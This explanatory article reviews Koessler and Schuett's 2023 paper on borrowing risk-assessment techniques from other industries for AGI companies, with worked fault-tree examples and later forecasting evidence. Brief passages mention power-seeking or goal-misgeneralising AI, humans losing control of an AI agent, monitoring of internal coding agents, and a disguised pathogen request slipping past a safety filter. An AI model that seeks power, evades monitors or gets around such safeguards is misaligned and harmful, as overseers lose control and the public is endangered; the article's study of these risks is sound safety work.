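# Koessler and Schuett's "Risk assessment at AGI companies" (2023)

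## What the paper set out to do and how it chose ten techniques

*Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* is a 2023 paper on how developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could assess the gravest dangers of their own products. Its authors are Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation. Finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories have established techniques for working out what might go wrong, how likely it is and whether the risk is acceptable. Koessler and Schuett reviewed these techniques, selected ten, and described how a company like OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic might use each one.

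Koessler and Schuett use "AGI companies" for firms whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as or better than humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The paper covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Koessler and Schuett expected risk managers in other industries to find the ten techniques obvious, and they wrote that the techniques would not suffice for catastrophic risks from AI. But they argued that AGI companies should at least not skip the easy step of looking at what other industries do.

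The authors posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 17 July 2023. They had presented earlier versions at GovAI's Winter Fellowship, where early-career people spend three months on a research project, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up*. Both authors trained in law. Koessler had also worked for the German government, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Leonie Koessler* page. Schuett, who has since changed his name to Freund, now leads GovAI's risk management team, according to GovAI's *Jonas Freund* profile. The paper seems to have stayed a preprint, since neither GovAI's page for it nor Freund's profile lists a journal.

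### The three steps

ISO 31000, a general standard from the international standards body ISO (2018), defines risk assessment as identification, analysis and evaluation, and Koessler and Schuett arrange their techniques in the same order. Identifying risks means finding and describing them. Analysing a risk means understanding its causes, consequences and likelihood, and how well the existing controls work. A control is any measure that makes an undesired event less likely or less harmful. Evaluating a risk means comparing the result of the analysis with the organisation's own criteria, then deciding whether to act, investigate further, keep the present controls or rethink the objective.

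Suppose a company worries that terrorists could use its model to create a new pathogen. In identification, the company lists that possibility. In analysis, it asks how users might get around the model's safeguards and how probable that is. In evaluation, it decides whether the risk is acceptable. ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2023, and it remains current, though an ISO committee draft is meant to replace it.

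The scheme fits AGI companies imperfectly in two respects. First, ISO treats risks as things that help or hinder an organisation in reaching its objectives, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be people outside the company. Koessler and Schuett address this in their selection of techniques. Second, evaluation needs a limit to compare the risk against. They assume that the company has already decided what level of risk to take, which is a large assumption, and leave the question of how it should decide to further research. Both have since published on risk thresholds.

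### The survey behind the premise

The paper's case for risk assessment at AGI companies drew on a survey that Schuett had led that spring. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AGI companies, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what such companies should do, and 51 of them replied. Of these, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that companies should take extensive measures to identify, analyse and evaluate risks before deploying a powerful model, and nobody disagreed. Similarly, 94% agreed that companies should conduct a risk assessment before training. The two statements averaged 1.9 and 1.6 on a scale from -2 to 2. However, the team found no public information about pre-training risk assessments at any company.

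These numbers show that people close to the field wanted risk assessment, but not which techniques would work. They also call for some caution because the team chose the experts itself, probably favouring people it knew. The team suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement too, since it is easier to endorse an assessment than a particular way of doing one. When the survey asked about enterprise risk management, with ISO 31000 as one of two examples, 25.5% of respondents answered "I don't know", a rather awkward result for a paper about borrowing from risk managers. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents had never encountered the frameworks, and suggested that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The survey is also not independent of the paper. In *New Survey*, their summary of the results, Schuett,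 Dreksler and colleagues thanked Koessler for research assistance.

### From more than 100 techniques to ten

Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010, a companion to ISO 31000 published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2019). IEC 31010 summarises a range of risk assessment techniques and gives guidance on choosing among them. They then searched for more techniques in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which they picked for their long tradition of risk assessment. For this search, they read textbooks and agency guidelines and consulted risk management experts. They found more than 100 techniques in total, although IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones.

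Koessler and Schuett used four criteria to narrow the list. They excluded techniques that work only for business risks, because a catastrophe affects society as a whole. This ruled out business impact analysis, which finds the processes a firm cannot do without. They also excluded techniques that neglect rare, extreme events. Value at risk, a measure of how much an investor might lose under normal market conditions, fails both criteria.

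The other two criteria rest on judgements about AGI companies as they were in 2023. Aviation and nuclear power have many techniques for making sure people perform routine tasks reliably. Koessler and Schuett left these techniques out because they saw no routine task at an AGI company that could lead to catastrophe if an employee got it wrong. They also left out many hardware reliability techniques, because they assumed that broken hardware matters much less to catastrophic risk from AI and because methods designed for hardware may not suit complex AI systems well.

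Of the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett preferred those that can handle complex interactions between events, bring together people with different knowledge, and give some clarity about future developments. They favoured qualitative methods because probabilities for unprecedented events are hard to estimate, but kept a few quantitative ones because a number can make a vague worry concrete. Where several techniques were very similar, they chose one to represent the group. They included system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) because it handles interactions well, even though IEC 31010 does not list it.

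| Technique | Step | Purpose | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Identification | To work out several possible futures and the risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Identification | To trace an undesired event back to its causes, category by category | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Identification | To sort risks into categories and find the gaps | Strongly recommended |
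| Causal mapping | Analysis | To draw how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Analysis | To collect expert estimates in repeated anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Analysis | To estimate how one event changes the likelihood of others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Analysis | To check the controls between causes, event and consequences | Recommended |
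| STPA | Analysis | To find ways in which safety measures can themselves become unsafe | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Evaluation | To put standard questions to staff before recurring decisions | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Evaluation | To rank risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |

The grades are the verbs Koessler and Schuett use in their recommendations, and they never explain the scale. Effort partly explains the grades, since they call cross-impact analysis and STPA complex and time-consuming. But typologies and the Delphi technique can also be very slow, and both got the top grade.

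### Typologies and taxonomies

Risks are categorized early in the process, and several of the other techniques depend on the categories. The categories can form a typology, which starts from concepts, or a taxonomy, which starts from empirical data, though in practice the two often blend. Aviation has a typology of human error that separates unsafe acts by individuals from latent conditions in the system around them. Biological laboratories use a taxonomy of viruses based on genome, structure and manner of replication. Koessler and Schuett think typologies suit AI catastrophes because nobody has data on them. They think taxonomies suit the sources of those catastrophes, such as dangerous model capabilities, because some data on these exists.

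To build a risk typology or taxonomy, a company sorts the risks it already knows about into categories that ideally do not overlap and leave nothing out. It then tries to fill the gaps, which can reveal new risks. Koessler and Schuett reproduce a grid by Google DeepMind researchers that crosses the technical source of an AI system's misalignment with the path to catastrophe. One source is a flawed objective that the system exploits; another is a goal that fitted the training environment but carries over badly to new ones. The paths are a single power-seeking system and the interaction of several systems. When the researchers placed the existing literature in the grid, two of the six cells stayed empty. Empty cells need investigation because the combination may be implausible or nobody may have thought about it yet.

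Koessler and Schuett do the same with a general typology of global catastrophes, which classifies them by the critical system affected, the way the harm spreads and the failure to prevent it. Its authors had mentioned only one catastrophic risk from AI, weaponisation. By combining the categories differently, Koessler and Schuett arrive at another, in which food supplies that depend entirely on AI systems collapse because people trusted the systems too much. This is a small demonstration with an invented example, but it shows how a company could use a table of categories to identify a risk that was not on its list.

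The categories can also supply the "bones" of a fishbone diagram, the driving forces in a scenario and the questions on a checklist, so a risk that fits no category may be missing from all three. Koessler and Schuett therefore want a company to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk, along with several taxonomies for each source, and to review them all regularly, perhaps every three or six months. This takes considerable effort; Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models, for example, had 23 authors.

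### Why fault trees are not on the list

The paper's appendix lists the rejected techniques, including fault tree analysis. This classic safety engineering technique derives an undesired event from combinations of causes joined by AND and OR. Koessler and Schuett rejected it because it treats each event as something that either happens or does not, which may be too simple for AI catastrophes, where many factors, such as competition between companies, are matters of degree and affect one another.

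Koessler and Schuett rejected fault trees as a separate technique, but they note that fault trees are implicit in fishbone diagrams and make up the left side of a bow tie, both of which they selected. They concede that these two techniques also can't represent feedback loops, but chose them because fishbone diagrams add categories of causes and bow ties add a focus on controls. A company that draws a bow tie will therefore be doing a fair amount of fault tree analysis anyway, and can expect the same weakness.

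### How far to trust the selection

Koessler and Schuett chose the ten techniques by judgement, without trying any of them at a company or scoring the candidates against their criteria. They explained their selection more fully than the only earlier review of several established techniques for AI, a 2017 chapter by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, which they criticised for giving no selection criteria. Their appendix gives reasons for excluding 35 techniques, but more than half of the original 100-odd are neither among those 35 nor among the ten chosen.

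Some of the reasons for excluding techniques are weak. In the appendix, Koessler and Schuett exclude the principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" because it is similar to a risk matrix but less common. Yet the principle takes into account how practicable it is to reduce a risk further, which an ordinary matrix of consequence and likelihood does not. They also exclude Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times to see how outcomes are distributed, partly because it plays down unlikely events. This is inconsistent with including cross-impact analysis, which usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation, as they acknowledge when discussing the limits of cross-impact analysis.

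Some of the paper's exclusions may now be out of date. Koessler and Schuett wrote that the techniques for routine human tasks would be worth reconsidering if employees came to oversee a dangerous AI system, and the hardware techniques if, among other things, one AI system kept another in check. Something close to both has happened at OpenAI, which uses one of its models to review the work of its internal coding agents and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Whether these agents count as dangerous is debatable, though they can access some company systems and inspect the code behind safeguards. Even if they don't, judging flagged cases is a routine task in which a mistake could matter. The case for including human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to err at each step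 of such a task, is therefore much stronger than it was in 2023.

Koessler and Schuett acknowledge other limits. They looked at catastrophic risks in isolation, although a company in financial trouble may be tempted to cut its safety work. They expected that AI would need its own techniques as well as borrowed ones. They admit that their suggestions are fairly general, so each company would have to adapt them.

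### When and how to use them

Koessler and Schuett advise companies to assess risks continuously. A company should survey its risks in the abstract at regular intervals and whenever circumstances change, and assess them again before each important decision. In 2023 companies concentrated on assessing risks just before deployment. Koessler and Schuett wanted them to start before training, because a model may already be dangerous while its developers are still training or testing it. They wanted assessments before smaller training runs, the final large run, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and even the tests for dangerous capabilities.

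There is no fixed rule for when to use each technique, and Koessler and Schuett advise using several on the same problem even where they overlap. ISO likewise says that combining techniques generally gives greater insight when severe events are hard to quantify. However, two methods that rely on the same experts, or on the same incomplete list of risks, can produce the same errors.

Participants also need to know the technique and the subject, or the exercise may produce a false sense of security. Koessler and Schuett suggest hiring experienced risk analysts, holding workshops across departments, and looking at human and organisational causes as well as technical ones. Above all, they insist that the results must affect decisions and that companies need structures to ensure this. They do not design those structures, and they warn that adopting a technique may be easier and cheaper than acting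 on its findings.

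## Techniques that map causes and safeguards, and what worked applications show

Five of the ten techniques help a company work out how a catastrophe could happen and which safeguards might stop it. Scenario analysis has the widest scope. A group picks the driving forces, which are the events or trends that will most affect its surroundings, and combines the two most important into a matrix of four possible futures. *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* includes an example from the energy industry, in which natural gas development goes well or badly and the government intervenes heavily or hardly at all. The group then writes a story of how each future might unfold and looks for risks in it.

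An AGI company could build scenarios from two trends that Koessler and Schuett mention, the open release of models and the approach of regulators. In the two scenarios where developers openly release strong models, for instance, a company's limits on the use of its own model protect the public less, because people can run a similar model themselves. Koessler and Schuett also suggest starting from emergencies, such as a leaked model, and working out what would follow. They concede that there is little evidence that scenarios produced this way come true, and that the technique gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose.

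Causal mapping suits events that influence one another. A group writes down events, clusters them and draws arrows between them, then looks for central events and feedback loops. One map in the paper has a loop in which ineffective regulation lowers support for new regulation.

### One event in three diagrams

Fishbone diagrams, fault trees and bow ties all start from a single undesired event. One of Koessler and Schuett's examples is users getting around an AI service's rate limits, which cap how many requests each customer can send in a given time. They could then, for example, collect enough of the model's answers to train another model. Koessler and Schuett analyse this event only with a bow tie, but the other two diagrams could start from it just as well.

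To draw a fishbone diagram, an analyst writes "users bypass the rate limits" at the head of the fish and adds a bone for each category of causes, such as technology, people, procedures and management. The analyst then keeps asking "why?" within each category. Under technology, users can bypass the limits because they can open several accounts, and they can open several accounts because signing up takes only an email address. Perhaps managers feared that a stricter check would put customers off, and that cause belongs under management. The analyst stops asking when the answers are no longer useful.

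A fishbone diagram is quick to draw, and Koessler and Schuett think it is less likely than plain brainstorming to miss causes. But it doesn't show whether one cause is enough to produce the event or several must occur together.

A fault tree does show this, with ANDs and ORs. In this example, a user gets around the limits by opening several accounts, OR stealing another customer's access key, OR using one key on many devices at once. Each route works only if somebody tries it AND the safeguard against it fails. The probabilities below are invented for illustration and cover one month.

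| Route | Somebody tries it | The safeguard then fails | Route succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several accounts | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Stolen key | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| One key on many devices | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For the AND, the analyst multiplies across each row. For the OR, the easiest method is to calculate the chance that every route fails and subtract it from one. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.95, or about 0.19. Adding the three probabilities would give 0.20, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the months in which two routes succeed.

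A bow tie diagram keeps these causes to the left of the event and adds consequences on the right, with controls on both sides. Koessler and Schuett put preventive controls between the causes and the event: authentication, rate limits tied to IP addresses, and a cap on the number of devices per key. The consequence is that users train other models on the answers. The reactive controls between the event and this consequence are automated alerts for unusual usage, human review of how customers use the service, and suspension of offending accounts.

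More elaborate bow ties also include the conditions that could weaken each control and the routine work that keeps it effective, such as maintenance and audits. For example, an alert for unusual usage becomes less useful if nobody adjusts it after a new product changes what usage is normal. A good bow tie therefore also reveals a company's weak points, and Koessler and Schuett warn that some of these diagrams need strong protection from malicious actors.

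### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the company adds a second safeguard against multiple accounts, so that a user must get past both an identity check and a limit tied to internet addresses. Each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose that both safeguards rely on the same customer database, and that errors in the database disable both 5% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall if it fails independently in about 5.3% of the remaining cases, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%. This is more than five times the chance for independent safeguards, although each safeguard is as reliable as before.

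The mistake also affects the estimate at the top of the tree, the chance that someone gets around the rate limits. With independent safeguards, that chance falls from 0.19 to about 0.12. With the shared database it falls only to about 0.15, so the company gets roughly half the improvement it expected. Dependence between the three original routes matters much less. However those routes are related, the chance that at least one succeeds must lie between 0.09 and 0.20.

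This bears on Koessler and Schuett's objection that fault trees reduce catastrophic risks to yes-or-no events in simple causal chains. Dependence between safeguards alone is no reason to reject fault trees, because an analyst can put the shared cause in the tree. Both safeguards fail if the database has an error, or if the identity check and the address limit each fail independently. The tree also yields minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the undesired one. Opening several accounts during a database error is one such combination, with two events instead of three.

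*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends fault trees for AI together with methods that handle dependence between events, such as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Its nodes can have more than two states, so it can also represent matters of degree.

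Feedback is harder to deal with because ordinary fault trees and Bayesian networks have no arrow leading back from the outcome to the causes. Touzet and colleagues describe attackers who learn from 100 failed phishing attempts and design the next one accordingly. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the danger. People trying to get around a rate limit can learn in the same way, and so can competing companies watching one another, the case that most worried Koessler and Schuett. The objection to fault trees is therefore sound for feedback but too strong in general.

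Touzet and colleagues' adaptations show how easy it is to make mistakes in such diagrams. In their sketch of a fault tree, the undesired event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The causes are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight, OR targeting of persuadable voters, OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. Read literally, this means amplification alone would be enough to destabilise the election, which can't be what they mean. The central event in their bow tie is humans losing control of a powerful AI agent, yet one of the controls meant to limit the damage afterwards is human oversight, which would already have been lost. These are short illustrations rather than finished analyses, and the bow tie at least makes the problem easy to spot.

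### How STPA works

A fault tree can include a shared cause only if somebody has thought of it. STPA gives analysts a more systematic way to look for such causes. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it for complex systems in which accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Koessler and Schuett explain it with an example from the STPA handbook, the wheel brakes of an aircraft:

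1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft.
2. They list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. One is the aircraft leaving its runway. Turning a hazard around gives a constraint: the aircraft must stay on the runway.
3. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what the commands act on and what feedback comes back. The flight crew, the automatic brake and the hydraulic controller all help to control the wheels.
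4. They go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. One unsafe control action is the crew failing to brake by hand during landing when the automatic brake is doing too little or nothing.
5. They look for causes. While the anti-skid system is working, the wheel speed signal may briefly drop to zero, which can give both automatic controllers a false picture of what the aircraft is doing.

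The last step reveals a shared cause much like the customer database. Two controllers rely on one signal, which can mislead both at once even if no part breaks.

Analysts look for four kinds of unsafe control action: a necessary command that is missing, a command that is wrong for the situation, one that comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and one that stops too soon or goes on too long.

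Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of a large language model. An automated filter checks whether the model's outputs comply with company policy, and a human team monitors the model after release. In their example, a user disguises a request for a laboratory protocol, the filter lets it through, and the human override comes too late. As a result, a malicious person obtains instructions for making a new pathogen.

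In STPA's terms, this example has two unsafe control actions, the filter's wrong approval and the team's late intervention. Touzet and colleagues stop at the harm, but an analyst using STPA would go on to ask why each action happened. The filter's developers may have tested it only on plainly worded requests. The team may review only what the filter flags, so the disguised request would never reach the team. In that case, the company would be wrong to count the team as an independent second safeguard, and a bow tie diagram showing the filter and the team as two successive barriers could easily hide the mistake.

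Koessler and Schuett think STPA is probably more useful for keeping AI systems under control than for giving them the right goals. They advise companies to start with bow ties and save STPA for complex problems.

### What Google found

Google has used STPA to prevent outages in its own services. Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas of MIT described a pilot in *STPA at Google* (2021). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They found defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about those defects earlier. This is an impressive result for a small effort, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The pilot also doesn't show how many of the four incidents the engineers could have prevented by spending the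 same time on another method.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, describe one outage. Google automatically reduces the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program that does this received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it sent no warning that the reduction was coming. The reduction eventually took effect and caused a significant outage.

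The program had followed its design. Google's engineers had paid close attention to how it adjusted quotas, but they understood much less well how it learned what each service was using. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that engineers across Google's systems often understand the commands better than the feedback. An analyst could have put "usage figure too low" and "nobody hears of the reduction" in a fault tree, but STPA makes it more likely that someone will think of them, because the analyst has to examine the feedback as well as the commands.

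Falzone and Treynor Sloss also write that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems each took only weeks of engineers' time and turned up hundreds of scenarios, which Google addressed before they caused outages. They don't break the scenarios down by severity or compare outage rates before and after. The evidence therefore shows that engineers using STPA find problems they had not known about, but not that STPA reduces accidents. To show that, Google would have to compare similar services with and without STPA over time. Nobody can make such a comparison for catastrophic risks from AI, because there is no series of catastrophes to count.

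Google has kept investing in STPA. It began with a class of 40 employees in 2021 and later built its own course, although plenty of teaching material and outside consultants were already available. In March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, two of whom were Google employees, were still teaching STPA for software outages (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026). An AGI company that wants to use STPA should probably budget for training as well as the analysis.

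### A trial on image generators

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues from McGill University and Google Research applied STPA to text-to-image products. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who had developed, evaluated or managed text-to-image systems. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and an artist using the product.

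At each stage the team applied both STPA and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that many industries use. In FMEA, an analyst lists the ways each step of a process or part of a system can fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get its priority. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, far less than Google's pilot took, though none of the six was meant to be complete.

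Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove newly coined English words. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, the product might be unable to draw what artists from those groups asked for. The team knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

Only STPA led the team to look at how departments work with each other. For instance, staff responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send the filtering rules to the product team too late, or the product team might never see the results of the filter that checks finished images. Rismani and colleagues point out that research on models tends to overlook such problems, partly because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

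The trial was limited to social and ethical harms, such as stereotyped or unwanted sexual images, and did not cover catastrophes. The authors did the analyses themselves rather than having the systems' developers do them, and none of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They compared their findings with the published literature but acknowledge that predictions of failures that haven't happened yet are hard to validate. In a follow-up, *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon turned the four main steps of STPA into guidelines for machine learning systems.

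### More causes, or different ones?

STPA's developers believe it does more than complement the older methods. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argued that techniques like fault trees overlook flawed requirements, software errors and bad interactions between components. He also admitted that people had so far applied STPA in an ad hoc way. Koessler and Schuett report the developers' claim that STPA identifies more causes than other techniques, but they also cite a textbook in which Marvin Rausand and Stein Haugen write that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones.

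The best evidence for the developers comes from aviation. Thomas and Van Houdt's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024) reports on a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Experts from NASA and from American, European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They then compared their results with the standard assessments and with problems found in operation, which the project had kept from them until then. The experts found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked.

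Keeping the known problems secret makes this a much better test than Google's review of its own past incidents. However, the comparison favoured STPA, because a flaw that comes to light only in operation is likely to be one that the standard assessment missed. The report's key findings include no count of flaws that the standard methods caught and STPA missed. Thomas was also evaluating a method he had helped to develop, and several of the findings are opinions, such as most participants' belief that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

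Rismani and colleagues' trial suggests otherwise. Across the three stages, FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 possible failures, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, for a total of 47 each. The tie is weak evidence, because the lists were incomplete and an unsafe control action is not quite the same as a failure. But with the same lead analyst, the same information and similar hours, STPA produced a list that was partly different from FMEA's and the same length.

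Rausand and Haugen's view therefore fits the evidence somewhat better. A fairer test would give equally skilled teams the same system and the same number of hours, and count what each method found and missed. Until someone runs such a test, a company that uses bow ties has good reason to add STPA but little reason to drop the bow ties.

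## Techniques that estimate and rank risks, and what forecasting studies show

Diagrams of causes and safeguards show a company how a catastrophe could happen. To decide which danger to deal with first, the company also needs to estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. For catastrophic risks from AI, these estimates have to come mostly from people's judgement. Four of the ten techniques in *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* collect such judgements or use them to rank risks.

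### The Delphi technique

The Delphi technique is a way of questioning experts so that they learn from one another without meeting. Suppose a company wants to know how likely a rival is to release a comparable model within three months of the company's own launch. In the first round, the company sends the question to a group of experts, from a handful to more than a hundred, and each replies alone with a probability and reasons. A facilitator then circulates the answers and reasons without names. In the second round, an expert who answered 20% may read that the rival has already finished training its model and raise their estimate to 60%, while another may find the same argument weak and keep their estimate. The process continues until the experts agree or stop changing their answers, typically after two to four rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague or change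 one's own answer.

Koessler and Schuett propose that, before a release, a company could use a Delphi exercise to estimate the probability of rivals' possible reactions, such as releasing similar models. The company could then ask how much a delay of a given length would lower each probability. OpenAI had already consulted professional forecasters before it launched GPT-4, and they predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure.

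Before training a new model, a company could ask experts which dangerous capabilities the model is likely to develop. The experts would see the planned architecture, data and computing power, and the dangerous capabilities of similar models. The company could then change its plans or prepare safeguards based on their answers. But outside experts would need information the company may not want to share, even under a non-disclosure agreement, and a thorough exercise can take weeks or months.

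### How far the accuracy evidence reaches

Koessler and Schuett base their account of the Delphi technique's accuracy on two publications. According to their summary of Rowe and Wright (1999), Delphi panels are usually more accurate than both the average of individual judgements and unstructured group discussion. This holds for quantities with known values and for near-term forecasts that researchers can soon check. Accuracy may depend heavily on how much detail the experts exchange between rounds, and on their knowledge and forecasting skill.

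The other publication, by Parenté and Anderson-Parenté (2011), seems to be the only study of long-term accuracy. It looked back at a 30-year forecast about the American mental health profession. The panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur, and for those it got the timing right to within about one to five years. Random guessing would get 14 or more right only about 1.5% of the time, so the panel's result was probably not luck. However, the facilitators had suggested the scenarios, so the panel did not have to think of them.

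A score of 14 out of 18 is also little help with rare events. A company deciding whether to train a model needs to know whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 0.1%, and a panel that is good at yes-or-no forecasts may still be unable to tell those apart. Forecasting rivals' reactions over the next few months is fairly similar to what Rowe and Wright reviewed, but forecasting a capability that no model has yet shown is much less similar, and forecasting a catastrophe is even less so. Koessler and Schuett warn against taking the results at face value.

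### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) have since applied the technique to AI on a much larger scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks but estimated severity only for those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

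They did this twice, once assuming no additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations ("pragmatic mitigations"). The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
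|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But even if the risks overlap completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, the chance of the most likely one.

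The definition of catastrophe partly explains these high numbers. It covers more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The financial threshold is far lower than the several million deaths Koessler and Schuett had in mind. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. They report that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

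The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how close the average is to the truth. Suppose every expert overestimates a risk by 10 percentage points and also makes a personal error of about 10 points in either direction. Averaging 100 experts reduces the personal errors to about 1 point but leaves the shared overestimate of 10 points. More rounds may not correct it either, since experts who share a mistaken assumption will find it in one another's reasons. Agreement among experts therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Saeri and colleagues found that this panel disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

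The experts' estimates may share an error, because the experts were chosen as specialists in AI risk rather than for a proven forecasting record, and some had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues also point to research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

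### Whether forecasters with strong records do better

Koessler and Schuett recommend bringing in outside forecasters with a strong track record, such as the group Samotsvety. Recent experience with AI counts against this recommendation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

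Some forecasts were far off. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

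These errors all went in the same direction, so averaging more forecasts of the same kind would not have corrected them. They were also about AI capabilities, which a company would ask forecasters about before training a model. A good record of forecasting geopolitics is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict what a company's next model will be able to do.

Todd's comparison has limits too. He scored his own forecasts among others, there were few questions, and much of the error may come from a single surprise, the faster progress that began in 2024. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Some people also overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

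Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will advance and still be right that society will cope with it, so this evidence doesn't show that superforecasters underestimate the risk of catastrophe. A sensible panel would probably include both AI specialists and skilled forecasters, and the company should check the forecasters' record on questions about AI in particular.

AI systems may now be able to do some of this forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A company could run such a system on its own computers, which could ease two of the problems with the Delphi technique, cost and secrecy. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting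 Agenda*, points out that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another. A company would face this kind of question if it wanted to predict how its rivals would react to the release of a model.

### Cross-impact analysis and checklists

Cross-impact analysis consists mostly of such conditional questions. A company lists events that might matter, such as a rival's next release, a new funding round and the founding of another AGI company. Experts then estimate how likely each event is by itself and how likely it would be if any one of the others happened. With 10 events, each expert makes 10 plain estimates and 90 conditional ones. Software uses the answers to map which events are most strongly related and to generate likely scenarios. The company can then change one estimate, or assume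 that it releases its model, and see how the other estimates change.

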